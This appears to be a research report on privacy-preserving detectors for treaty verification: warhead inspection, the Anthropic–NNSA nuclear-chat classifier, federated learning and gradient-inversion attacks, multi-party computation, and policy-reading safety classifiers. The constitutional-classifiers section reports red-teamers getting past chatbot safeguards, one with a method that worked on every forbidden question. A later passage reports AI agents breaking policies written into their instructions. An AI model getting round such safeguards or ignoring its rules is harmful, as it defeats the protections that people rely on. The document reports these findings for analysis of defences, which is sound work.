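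Both sides would help build the detector. The host declares its nuclear material, and the inspecting side builds computer models from the declaration while the host supervises. The two sides then run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program together. They also prepare numbered rods and bubble detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which ones to check. At the inspection, the host assembles the plate, and the inspector turns on the neutron source and enters the counts into the program, which outputs "real" or "fake". Building the network jointly means neither side has to accept a finished one from the other, and this approach could be useful for any shared detector.

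The evidence that it works is thin. Lyu and colleagues did not build the plate or measure any object. They show pictures of simulated readings in which real and fake warheads look different, but don't say how often the network was right. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, which reprints a South China Morning Post report, claims "extremely high accuracy" but also gives no number. According to the report, the project had to train and test the network on sensitive data, convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries to adopt it. The report treats only the training and testing as complete. Even that seems to overstate the progress, because the network has never been given a real measurement.

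Simulating warheads can also require secret design data. Many of the published pictures are based on a simplified warhead that academic researchers described in 1990. To check that the network worked on other designs, Lyu and colleagues simulated several more, whose details they said they could not publish. A Chinese laboratory can use designs like these in its own simulations without telling anyone. Under the treaty procedure, though, the inspecting side would build the models and would need design data to make them realistic.

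Even a declaration limited to the nuclear material might reveal too much. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) lists the amount and isotopic composition of the materials among the facts inspectors must not learn, and notes a widespread view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids revealing them. The two sides could run the simulations in a sealed room, but they would again face all the difficulties of building one. Or they could simulate a wide range of invented designs, as the nuclear-test team did, and hope the range includes the real ones.

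The plate probably hides less than it appears to in the pictures. The inspecting side sees all 1,024 counts as well as the verdict. It knows the strength of the neutron source and the share of holes that are filled, and it helped to build the simulator. It could probably use the total count to make a fair estimate of how much uranium-235 the object contains. Repeated measurements would reveal more, because averaging the readings over many random patterns should cancel much of the scrambling and recover the object's outline. Lyu and colleagues did not test what a determined inspector could reconstruct.

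Repeated rounds may also catch fewer cheats than the scheme is meant to catch. As in the game of marbles, extra rounds help only if each one gives an independent chance of catching the cheat. If the network wrongly accepts a certain kind of fake because the training data contained nothing like it, it may accept that fake in every round.

Most importantly, the detector does not check whether the object is a warhead. Lyu and colleagues also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same total mass and enrichment as a warhead, and decided that the network should call them real. They take this as evidence of secrecy, reasoning that a network which treats a warhead and a pile of uranium alike cannot be revealing the warhead's design. But a host could then hand over loose uranium, keep the warhead's other components and still pass. In effect the scheme is an attribute test for uranium, with a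 neural network doing the measuring. (It is designed around uranium-235 and would need a different approach for plutonium.)

That may be good enough for a treaty concerned only with amounts of material, like the American plan of the 1960s. A treaty that limits the number of warheads needs a detector that can tell a warhead from loose uranium. The network would have to learn how the two differ, and those differences are part of the warhead's design, so the training data would have to include them.

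### A detector for conversations about nuclear weapons

The United States has already built a detector for which one party had the dangerous knowledge and the other had the private data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether chatbots could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It began testing models from the AI company Anthropic in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

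In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into harmful and harmless. The NNSA could not share classified information about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After spending a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

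Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

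This division of labour lets the experts apply secret knowledge without writing it down, because they only have to say whether a prompt's label is right. Each answer reveals a little about what they consider dangerous, but far less than a real example would. Between hostile states, the side without the knowledge might submit carefully chosen prompts to learn more, so the experts would have to limit how many they judged.

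In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A detector with a false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent can still raise no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts. On real traffic, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber true ones.

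The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A separate Anthropic tool summarises several flagged conversations together, and this extra context showed they were harmless. Anthropic can do this because it already holds the conversations. In a treaty, the inspected side would have to supply the extra context.

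The classifier also showed promise on real traffic, where it flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some Anthropic testers who hadn't been told about the classifier. But Anthropic gives no error rates for real conversations. The miss rate would be especially hard to measure, because someone would have to find the harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

The list of signs has a limitation that more synthetic prompts would not fix. If a question is suspicious only because of a classified fact, listing it might give away the fact. The NNSA would have to leave it off, and the classifier might then miss the people who know the most. Test prompts drawn from the same shareable material would be unlikely to reveal the gap. A state writing a similar list for a rival would presumably leave off much more.

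A detector built this way also depends on continued cooperation. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. Rivals could expect worse disputes, and would need to agree in advance on who may keep using the detector and how to update it if one side withdraws.

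### Examples generated from written rules

Anthropic has also trained classifiers largely from a written set of rules instead of expert examples. This looks a lot like what treaty partners need, since they begin with an agreed text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the rules a constitution. It lists the kinds of content a chatbot may and may not produce. For example, a chatbot may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

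A language model without the usual safety training writes questions in every category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers also translate and rephrase this material and add known tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Contractors supply more harmless questions, so the company doesn't have to use its customers' conversations. The researchers train one classifier to check what users ask and another to check the chatbot's answer as it appears, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

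Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that Claude refused, an increase that could be due to chance, and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

People were harder to stop than the machine-written attacks. In a trial of an earlier version, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get full answers to ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week and offered cash prizes for getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people did in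 the last two, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. A state trying to evade a treaty would have far more time and money than these volunteers, although it might not get the instant feedback that the website gave them.

In 2026, Anthropic described a new version that refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of real use and added about 1 percent to computing costs. Testers attacked it for 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on every question. Part of the improvement came from reading the chatbot's internal calculations as it writes an answer. Anthropic can do that with its own model, but a shared detector could do it only if the inspected side gave it access to the internal calculations of a model that may be a state secret.

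Two states could use the same method to turn a treaty into training data. They would write the rules together, and either side could examine any example it found suspicious. But a model that can write a realistic forbidden answer about chemistry may write one that works, so the states could not publish the whole collection.

Sharing training data can help rival states evade the detector. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system, but states that build a detector together can't keep its training data from each other. Each would know which tricks the detector was trained on and could look for others. The states could add secret examples of their own to cover more tricks, but they would then be back to training a shared detector on secret data, which the substitutes were meant to avoid.

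### Pictures of imaginary power plants

Written rules work well for chemistry questions because language models have learned from so much public text. Much less material exists for many treaties. Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) faced this shortage in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, when they wanted pictures of nuclear sites for a treaty-monitoring exercise. Real sites are few, and buying detailed satellite pictures of them every day is expensive.

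The team used a video game engine to model an imaginary nuclear power plant, with adjustable time of day, clouds, cooling-tower steam and number of cars in the car park. An image generator then made the rough picture look like a photograph. It tended to lose details such as the cars and steam, so the team pasted them back in. The result still had oddly simplified streets and inconsistent shadows. When the team used strong settings to make the generator show autumn or winter, it drew the background as if seen from near the ground, because its training data included few satellite pictures.

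Image generators have improved a great deal since 2024, and better ones would remove most of these flaws. But Hoster and colleagues point out another problem that would remain, which is that the generated plants look the way people expect. The team based the layout on what it knew about real plants and took the photographic style from a picture of one, and the generator's version of a "nuclear power plant" came from whatever pictures it was trained on. The team did not train a detector on the generated pictures, but one trained on them would presumably learn to detect plants with the expected look, and a state building a secret plant would try to make it look like something else.

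The states in the running case would have the same difficulty with meter readings from large data centres. A generative model could perhaps produce more varied and realistic readings than the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, but someone would first have to train it on real readings. Only the operators have these, and the model might reproduce parts of them.

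## Training together while each side keeps its own examples

The operators of large data centres could use their real meter readings to train a shared detector without giving the readings to anyone. In federated learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends back only the changes to the model's adjustable numbers.

Many companies use this method because the law prevents them from pooling their data. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electricity companies that want to predict demand on local grids. European law protects readings from household smart meters, so the companies can't gather them in one place, but a shared model can learn from each meter separately.

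Training at home would spare two rival states much of the trouble of a sealed room. Neither would have to send its recordings to a jointly guarded site and have them wiped afterwards. Each could train on its best disguises and repeat the training whenever new chips came into use. But each side would still have to send its changes to the model, so the method's safety depends on how much those changes reveal about the recordings.

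### One round between two states

Federated learning between states A and B would run as follows:

1. The states agree on a design for the detector and on starting values for its adjustable numbers. Each takes a copy.
2. Each state trains its copy on its own recordings and works out how much each number has changed. This list of changes is its update.
3. Each state sends its update to a server, along with the number of recordings it used.
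4. The server averages the two updates, giving more weight to the state with more recordings, and adds the result to the old model.
5. Both states receive the new model and return to step 2, until the detector stops improving.

If A has $n_A$ recordings and its training changes a number by $\Delta_A$, and likewise for B, the server calculates

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{n_A\,\Delta_A + n_B\,\Delta_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

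This rule is called federated averaging. (Meijer and colleagues use a simpler version in which every party counts equally.)

Suppose one of the detector's numbers starts at 0.50. Training on State A's 300 recordings raises it by 0.12, and training on State B's 100 recordings lowers it by 0.04. The average change, weighted by number of recordings, is (300 × 0.12 − 100 × 0.04) / 400 = 0.08, so the next round starts from 0.58. A real detector has thousands or millions of such numbers, and the server does the same calculation for each.

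If A has recorded a disguise that B has never seen, B's copy also gets better at catching it. But the averaging can go wrong when the parties' data are too different. *Project Aurora* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements study of money laundering, warns that a federated model may then work poorly. Two states with different chips and differently built data centres could well have this problem.

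### What an update gives away

A state calculates its update from its recordings, and a rival can sometimes work backwards from the update to the recordings. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start from a simple case. In a common type of neural network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every reading by a weight, adds up the results and adds a number called the bias. If only one recording activates a unit, a training step changes the bias by some amount and changes each weight by that amount times the matching reading. Suppose an update changes three weights by 0.80, 1.10 and 0.76, and the bias by 0.02. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives the original readings, 40, 55 and 38.

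When several recordings activate the same unit, the division gives a meaningless blend of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi therefore recover the recordings in stages. Once they have recovered one, they calculate what it contributed to the rest of the update and subtract it. This often leaves another unit with only one unknown recording, which they can then recover.

They tested the attack on pictures, with a server that followed the rules and only studied the update it received. The attack recovered 94 to 100 percent of the pictures in batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks that used a single update had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the server tampered with the model. The new attack also recovered each picture's label, so in the running case a rival would learn which recordings a state had labelled as violations.

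The test favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers, its numbers were still at their random starting values, and the party under attack took a single training step before sending its update. A state could take many steps on hundreds of recordings before sending its own, which would mix the recordings' contributions more thoroughly.

Most other attacks work by trial and error. The attacker makes up a recording, calculates the update it would produce, and adjusts the recording until that update matches the real one. Meijer and colleagues did this with electricity readings, which resemble the power readings in the running case. On most of the network types they tried, their errors were two to ten times smaller than those of earlier attacks, partly because their method looks for the cycles and trends that such readings usually contain. They also assumed that the attacker had similar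 data from elsewhere, as a state with its own data centres would. Networks that carry a memory from one reading to the next were harder to attack, since different recordings can leave the same memory.

The attacks are also spreading to new settings. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that work on large batches, combine leaks from many rounds, or recover text from updates to language models.

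Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, think the danger is narrower than such results suggest. They attacked modern image-recognition networks set up much as they would be in practice, and concluded that trial-and-error reconstruction is unlikely to work on them, even when an update comes from a single picture. Three networks that locate objects in pictures all withstood the attacks under normal training, and only one became vulnerable under a less common setting.

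This is consistent with the result of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, because Valadi and colleagues left out attacks that calculate the answer directly. They also assumed that the server follows the rules and has no detailed knowledge of what the data look like. Neither assumption is safe between hostile states. A rival knows what a large training run looks like on a power meter, and could spend years on one set of updates. It might not need a full reconstruction, since the speed of the power cycle alone is revealing. A detector that reads meters could also be small and simple, which would make it more like the network that leaked than the ones that resisted.

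Doubts about whether federated learning keeps data private can be enough to stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used the method to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority found that the model updates might allow one provider to reconstruct the other's private data, and the project was not extended. Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning, provided that someone has properly assessed the risks, but a defence ministry would probably take longer to persuade.

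A server that breaks the rules can do more damage. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered over 90 percent of batches of several hundred by choosing the model's numbers so that each unit responds to only a few recordings. Valadi and colleagues point out that the parties can often detect such tampering. Two states could also choose the starting values by a joint coin flip, so that neither side controls them. In later rounds, though, the model depends on both sides' updates, so a state might be able to send an update designed to make the other's next update reveal more.

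Encrypting the updates sent to the server hides their contents from outsiders but not their timing. Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, recorded the traffic between three small Nvidia computers, one acting as server and two as participants. They could always distinguish training from inference using the traffic alone, and they identified the stage of a federated round 95.9 percent of the time. A rival could therefore see how long each training stage took, and perhaps guess how many recordings the other state had. Sending messages of a fixed size on a fixed schedule should prevent this.

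### Adding up the updates in secret

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the parties can try to hide everything else. *Secure aggregation* does this with random numbers that cancel out. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Party $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

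$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v} \pmod{R}$$

where $p_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with party $v$, and $p_{v,u} = -p_{u,v}$. The "mod R" means that numbers wrap round at R, like hours on a clock, so a masked update is equally likely to be any number and reveals nothing.

In the earlier example, A's change multiplied by its number of recordings is 0.12 × 300 = 36, and B's is −0.04 × 100 = −4. If their mask is 517 and we ignore the wrapping, A sends 36 + 517 = 553 and B sends −4 − 517 = −521. The server adds these to get 32, then divides by 400 to get the correct average of 0.08, without receiving 36 or −4.

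But this protects neither state from the other. B knows that the number went from 0.50 to 0.58, so the average change was 0.08. It multiplies by 400 to get 32, subtracts its own −4 and is left with A's 36. Dividing by 300 gives A's change, 0.12. B can repeat this for every number in the model to recover A's complete update, just as if there had been no masks, and A can do the same to B. Hiding how many recordings each side used would hardly help, since B would have only one unknown to guess for the whole model.

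Better equipment does not solve this. The two states could add their updates in an enclave or a sealed room without leaking anything, but both need the new model to train the next round, and that model reveals the secret.

Larger groups are much safer than pairs. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) describes a scheme that protects each party's update even if the server colludes with all but two of the parties. With ten parties, the server and eight colluders would still learn only the sum of the other two updates. With two parties, the guarantee allows for no colluders, and in a treaty between rivals each party has to treat the other as a colluder.

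Two rivals, A and B, could therefore invite a third state, C, to join the training. B could then recover only the sum of A's and C's updates, as long as C kept its update secret. But C must contribute something that B can't predict. If C trained on public recordings, B could repeat the training, work out C's update and subtract it from the sum to get A's. A neutral country without large data centres may have no secret recordings to train on. It could add random noise instead, which is the basic idea of differential privacy, but noise makes the detector less accurate.

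Adding allies may not help much either. In a treaty between two alliances of five states, each alliance could pool its members' updates and subtract them from the total, leaving the sum of the other alliance's updates. That sum would hide which member contributed what, but the alliance as a whole would have little protection.

Some parts of the model may also have fewer contributors than others. If only one party's update changes a particular parameter, the sum of the updates reveals that change exactly. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore proposes a scheme that withholds the sum for each parameter unless enough parties have contributed to it. The scheme requires five contributions when up to three parties may be colluding, so that at least two are honest. With two states, one of which may be dishonest, it would require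 three contributions and so would never release anything.

Even a large group does not hide everything about its members. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) studies attacks that infer general properties of one party's data from the sums. For example, if only one state in the group used a certain type of chip, a rival might be able to tell when recordings from that chip were used in training.

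### Revealing only the finished detector

The subtraction works because each state sees the model after every round. With secure multi-party computation, the states can do all the training together without either seeing the other's data or any intermediate model.

One way to do this is to split every secret into random parts. A splits its 36 into 812 and −776, keeps the first and gives the second to B. B splits its −4 into −305 and 301, gives the first to A and keeps the second. A now holds 812 − 305 = 507, and B holds −776 + 301 = −475. Neither number means anything on its own, but they add up to 32, the sum of 36 and −4. The states leave the sum in these two parts and use the parts in the next step.

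Adding split numbers is easy, as the example shows. To multiply them, the two computers have to exchange some masked values, and comparing split numbers takes more exchanges. These operations are enough to train a neural network. The recordings, the updates and the model stay split throughout training, and the states join only the two parts of the finished detector.

Unlike secure aggregation, this can work with exactly two parties. B still knows its own recordings and can study the finished detector for traces of A's, but it sees no intermediate models from which to subtract its own contribution. The states could also leave the detector split between them and run it jointly on each new set of meter readings, revealing only the verdict. That would give the same narrow output as a sealed room at every site. However, every inspection would then need both states' computers, so the inspected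 state could block an inspection by switching its computer off.

The usual objection to these methods is that they need too many computing resources. Another method of this kind, homomorphic encryption, allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting them. In Project Aurora in 2023, BIS tried to use it for everything, with free software, but the encrypted bank transactions took up too much space, even on a group of machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. BIS instead encrypted only the details that identified people and added random noise to the rest. It noted at the time that costs were falling rapidly.

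A detector for meter readings might be small enough to be practical. A network with 10,000 adjustable numbers could be trained on 100 passes through 1,400 recordings, about as many as Rahman and Tajdari collected. Training takes roughly three multiplications per adjustable number each time it uses a recording, or 4.2 billion in total. If the states exchange 32 bytes for each multiplication, they exchange about 134 gigabytes, which is what 128 chips training the Llama model exchange in about a second.

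The true figure would be much higher, because the states also have to make comparisons, prepare random numbers and check that each is following the procedure. But even a thousand times as much data would take only about 30 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The amount of data therefore probably wouldn't stop two states from training a small detector this way, though it very likely would if the detector were based on a large language model.

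### Screening against a secret list

SecureDNA is a free system that screens orders for custom DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. It already uses cryptography to keep both the orders and the list secret, though it doesn't train a model. A customer's order may be a trade secret. The list has to be secret too because, according to SecureDNA, adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would give adversaries a blueprint.

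The system turns each short stretch of an order into a number, $x$, and in outline does the following:

1. The manufacturer's computer picks a random number $r$ and sends $x^r$ to a key server, which can't tell what $x$ was.
2. The key server raises this to the power of a secret key, $k$, and returns $x^{rk}$.
3. The manufacturer's computer undoes the effect of $r$, which leaves $x^k$, and sends that to the database.
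4. The database holds $h^k$ for every dangerous sequence $h$. If $x^k$ is among them, the order contains a dangerous sequence.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which it is impractical to work back from $x^k$ to $x$. The key $k$ matters because DNA sequences are guessable. Without it, anyone who stole the database could run every known virus through the same calculation and see which ones matched. Several servers each hold part of the key, so no single server can test guesses this way either.

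*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that the system screened 67 million base pairs of real orders. Researchers later had to repair one of the system's communication protocols, even though the underlying mathematics was sound. A treaty system would therefore need a thorough review of much more than its cryptography.

The method can find only what is on the list. SecureDNA also lists variants that its designers predict would work equally well, so that it can catch altered sequences. Nobody could list every variant of a training run's power recording, since two recordings never match exactly. States might be able to check a data centre's software against a secret list of known training programs, but a cheat could avoid a match by changing a few characters.

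If the inspected state cannot read the list, the inspecting state could also abuse it. It could add entries unrelated to the treaty, such as a file from a weapons project, and learn from a match that the inspected state has that file. To prevent this, both states, or someone they both trust, would have to approve every entry.

### Trials with banks

Banks have tried federated detectors on a larger scale. A criminal can spread payments over several banks so that no bank sees the whole scheme, and privacy rules limit what banks may tell each other. Swift, a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions, set out to train a shared fraud detector without pooling customer data.

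*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a plan in which Swift would send each bank a detector it had already trained to notice unusual payments. The bank would train it further on its own payments, including labelled past frauds, and return an update. A server managed by Swift would combine the updates inside a hardware enclave, using secure aggregation so that it could not tell which bank had contributed what.

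Swift (2025) announced the results in September 2025. Thirteen institutions took part, using ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift did not say how many frauds either model missed or how many false alarms each raised. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

BIS also used artificial data in Project Aurora, but it compared several ways for banks to work together. The baseline was a single bank using fixed rules, such as flagging payments just below a reporting limit.

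| Arrangement | Share of money launderers found | Fewer false alarms than one bank using rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank using rules | up to 25% | – |
| One bank using machine learning | over 50% | about 40% |
| Banks share only updates | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Banks pool protected data within each country and share updates across borders | 70% | over 75% |
| Banks pool protected data across borders | 75% | 80% |

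The advantage of sharing updates is uncertain because the BIS figures are not quite consistent. The BIS reports in its detailed results that the method found slightly under 70 percent of launderers, but says in its summary that the method found twice as many as the rules did, which would be about 50 percent. If the lower figure is right, the banks gained little or nothing over a single bank using machine learning. False alarms fell by about 40 percent either way.

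Pooling did better because laundering is a pattern of payments between banks, and a bank with even an excellent federated model still sees only its own part of it. This weakness should matter less for a ban on large training runs, since a run in one building shows up on that building's meters. It would matter if a state spread a run over many distant sites, which Scher and Thiergart thought possible.

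Aurora also relied on what BIS calls a trusted central server. BIS acknowledges that an attacker might reconstruct data from the updates. It suggests secure aggregation or multi-party computation as a remedy but tested neither. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2025) announces a second phase and lists trials in real-world conditions among the remaining work.

Banks can also share warnings without training a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies Workshop Proceedings* (2025) describes a system for asking whether other banks consider an account risky. A bank sends an encrypted question to a hub, which passes it to the other banks and hides both who asked and who had flagged the account. If only two rivals used the hub, it couldn't hide either identity, because each would know that any question or flag came from the other.

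### From banks to hostile states

Each bank in these trials loses money to fraud by other people, so it has good reason to supply honest examples. Under a treaty, the detector will inspect the same parties that train it. A state that intends to cheat gains from a worse detector, and under federated learning it could poison the training because nobody else sees its recordings.

Banks also have a network operator they already trust and courts that can punish one bank for misusing another's data, but they still worry about what they may share. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, specified which fraud data banks can exchange. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that a banking lobby group welcomed this but still wanted Congress to write the protection for sharing into law. Banks with enough legal protection may not need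 federated learning. According to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026), five banks in Singapore have begun pooling their transaction data to find scams.

A treaty could set out similar permissions, but rival states have no common court to enforce them, whereas a bank that misuses another's data can be fined. A state could secretly reconstruct its rival's recordings from the updates on its own computers, and keep what it learned even if the treaty collapsed. The protection would have to come almost entirely from the mathematics. For two parties, that means multi-party computation instead of the averaging that the banks tested.

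The trials also had plenty of labelled violations, because fraud is common and a bank can admit to being a victim without admitting to a crime. With thirteen banks, secure aggregation also hides which of them supplied the fraud examples. With only two states, B knows that any violation it did not supply came from A. Multi-party computation can hide whether A supplied any violations during training, but it cannot create recordings of violations that an honest state does not have.

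## Detecting violations without examples of violations

The shortage of real violations would matter less if a detector didn't need examples of them. A general AI model could check the evidence against the treaty, or a narrower detector could learn what lawful activity looks like and flag anything else.

### A general model that reads the rule

Duddu and He's system, in which a sealed language model answers questions about private documents, resembles an earlier proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model can take the place of a neutral third party, an arrangement it calls a trusted capable model environment. Before anyone submits data, the parties agree on the model, its written instructions, the kind of data it may receive and the answers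 it may give.

One of their examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' private data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model receives the company's code, access to its database, and a question both sides have approved. It can answer only "YES" or "NO". Nobody has to collect examples of badly stored data, because the model has already learned what safe storage involves.

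The model must also be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between uses. Otherwise a secret from one inspection might surface in a later one. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an openly published model built directly into hardware. The parties would X-ray the hardware and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to clear its memory. The researchers would accept hardware enclaves as a substitute for now, but they warn that those on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not guarantee statelessness.

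They accept that this protection is weaker than cryptography. Nobody can prove that the model will answer correctly, partly because an instruction in ordinary language has no exact mathematical meaning. In their one experiment, they gave Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. It had to check whether a proposed colouring of each network gave linked points different colours. It was right 35 percent of the time and accepted only 14 percent of the correct colourings. A treaty detector with the same error rates would wrongly accuse most parties that had complied.

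Today's models are far stronger, so the score matters little. More usefully, Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly. Treaty partners could likewise use a model to draft checking software that both sides read before anyone runs it. This would work for precise rules, but probably not for questions such as whether a job's stated purpose is genuine.

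### Classifiers that read a written policy

Technology companies already use rule-reading detectors to moderate what people post and what chatbots write. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two that anyone can download. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons in writing about whether the text breaks the policy. An ordinary classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, and engineers must retrain it whenever the rule changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they only edit the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers policies on teenagers' safety that developers can paste in.

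OpenAI recommends this approach for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, which is also true of treaty partners. But the approach still depends on examples of violations of other rules. OpenAI first developed it by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements about whether texts broke various policies, hoping that the skill would carry over to new ones.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, where an answer counted only if it was right on all of them. The larger model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it was built from and 43.2 percent for gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's best models. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, and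 suggests training one for more complex risks.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) set a harder test. It gave models 1,000 long chatbot conversations, each with policies of roughly 16 to 33 rules, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right set of rules.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
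|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same, rewritten in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Naming the exact set is a strict standard because one mistake among 33 rules counts as failure. GPT-5.5 seems to have judged about 96 percent of individual rules correctly at the easiest level and 91 to 94 percent at the hardest, based on the other error figures that Zhang and colleagues give. Newer models will probably do better, but even a 4 percent error rate would be too high where violations are rare.

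The results with invented terms matter most here, because treaty negotiators would also have to invent definitions, such as what counts as a single training run and which runs are exempt. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, overlooking context that ruled it out. A state could exploit this by describing a banned run in the language of an exempt one.

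A detector that is given a rule may not use the rule to reach its verdict. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". A small general model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict correctly 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply policies, did so only 36 percent of the time. It had apparently learned what bad conversations usually look like and often relied on that instead. Two states could run this check on a proposed detector without revealing anything secret, since they need only edit the rules.

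Later in 2026, developers improved these detectors further by training them. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was right 89.3 percent of the time on one set of user-written policies and 71.8 percent on another. Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon found in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) that writing a policy into an AI agent's instructions did not reliably stop it from breaking the policy. They had agents act in simulated environments, recorded which actions complied, and trained a separate guard model on the results. With the guard, attacks succeeded 40 to 44 percent less often than with written instructions alone, and the system refused fewer harmless actions. Some of that gain may come from having a second model check the first, but Shang and colleagues also found that training improved enforcement. So even developers who start from a written policy still find it worthwhile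 to create examples of violations.

### What a general model may not know

All of these tests used text, which a model can largely interpret without specialist knowledge. A ban on large training runs doesn't describe what one looks like on a power meter, so a general model would have to know that already. It might have learned about the once-a-second rhythm from published research, but it is unlikely to have learned how a particular state's data centres behave or how that state would disguise a run. With nuclear weapons, most of the relevant knowledge is classified. A state could train the model on its own secrets, but that would bring back the problem of supplying secret examples. A very capable model might work out possible disguises from engineering principles, though none of these studies tested that.

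The model would do best with evidence it can read, such as the code and logs of a computing job. Those are among the most sensitive records a data centre has, so this approach avoids collecting violations but requires deeper access to the inspected side. It would fit well in a sealed room like Cankaya's, where the computers already have access to such records.

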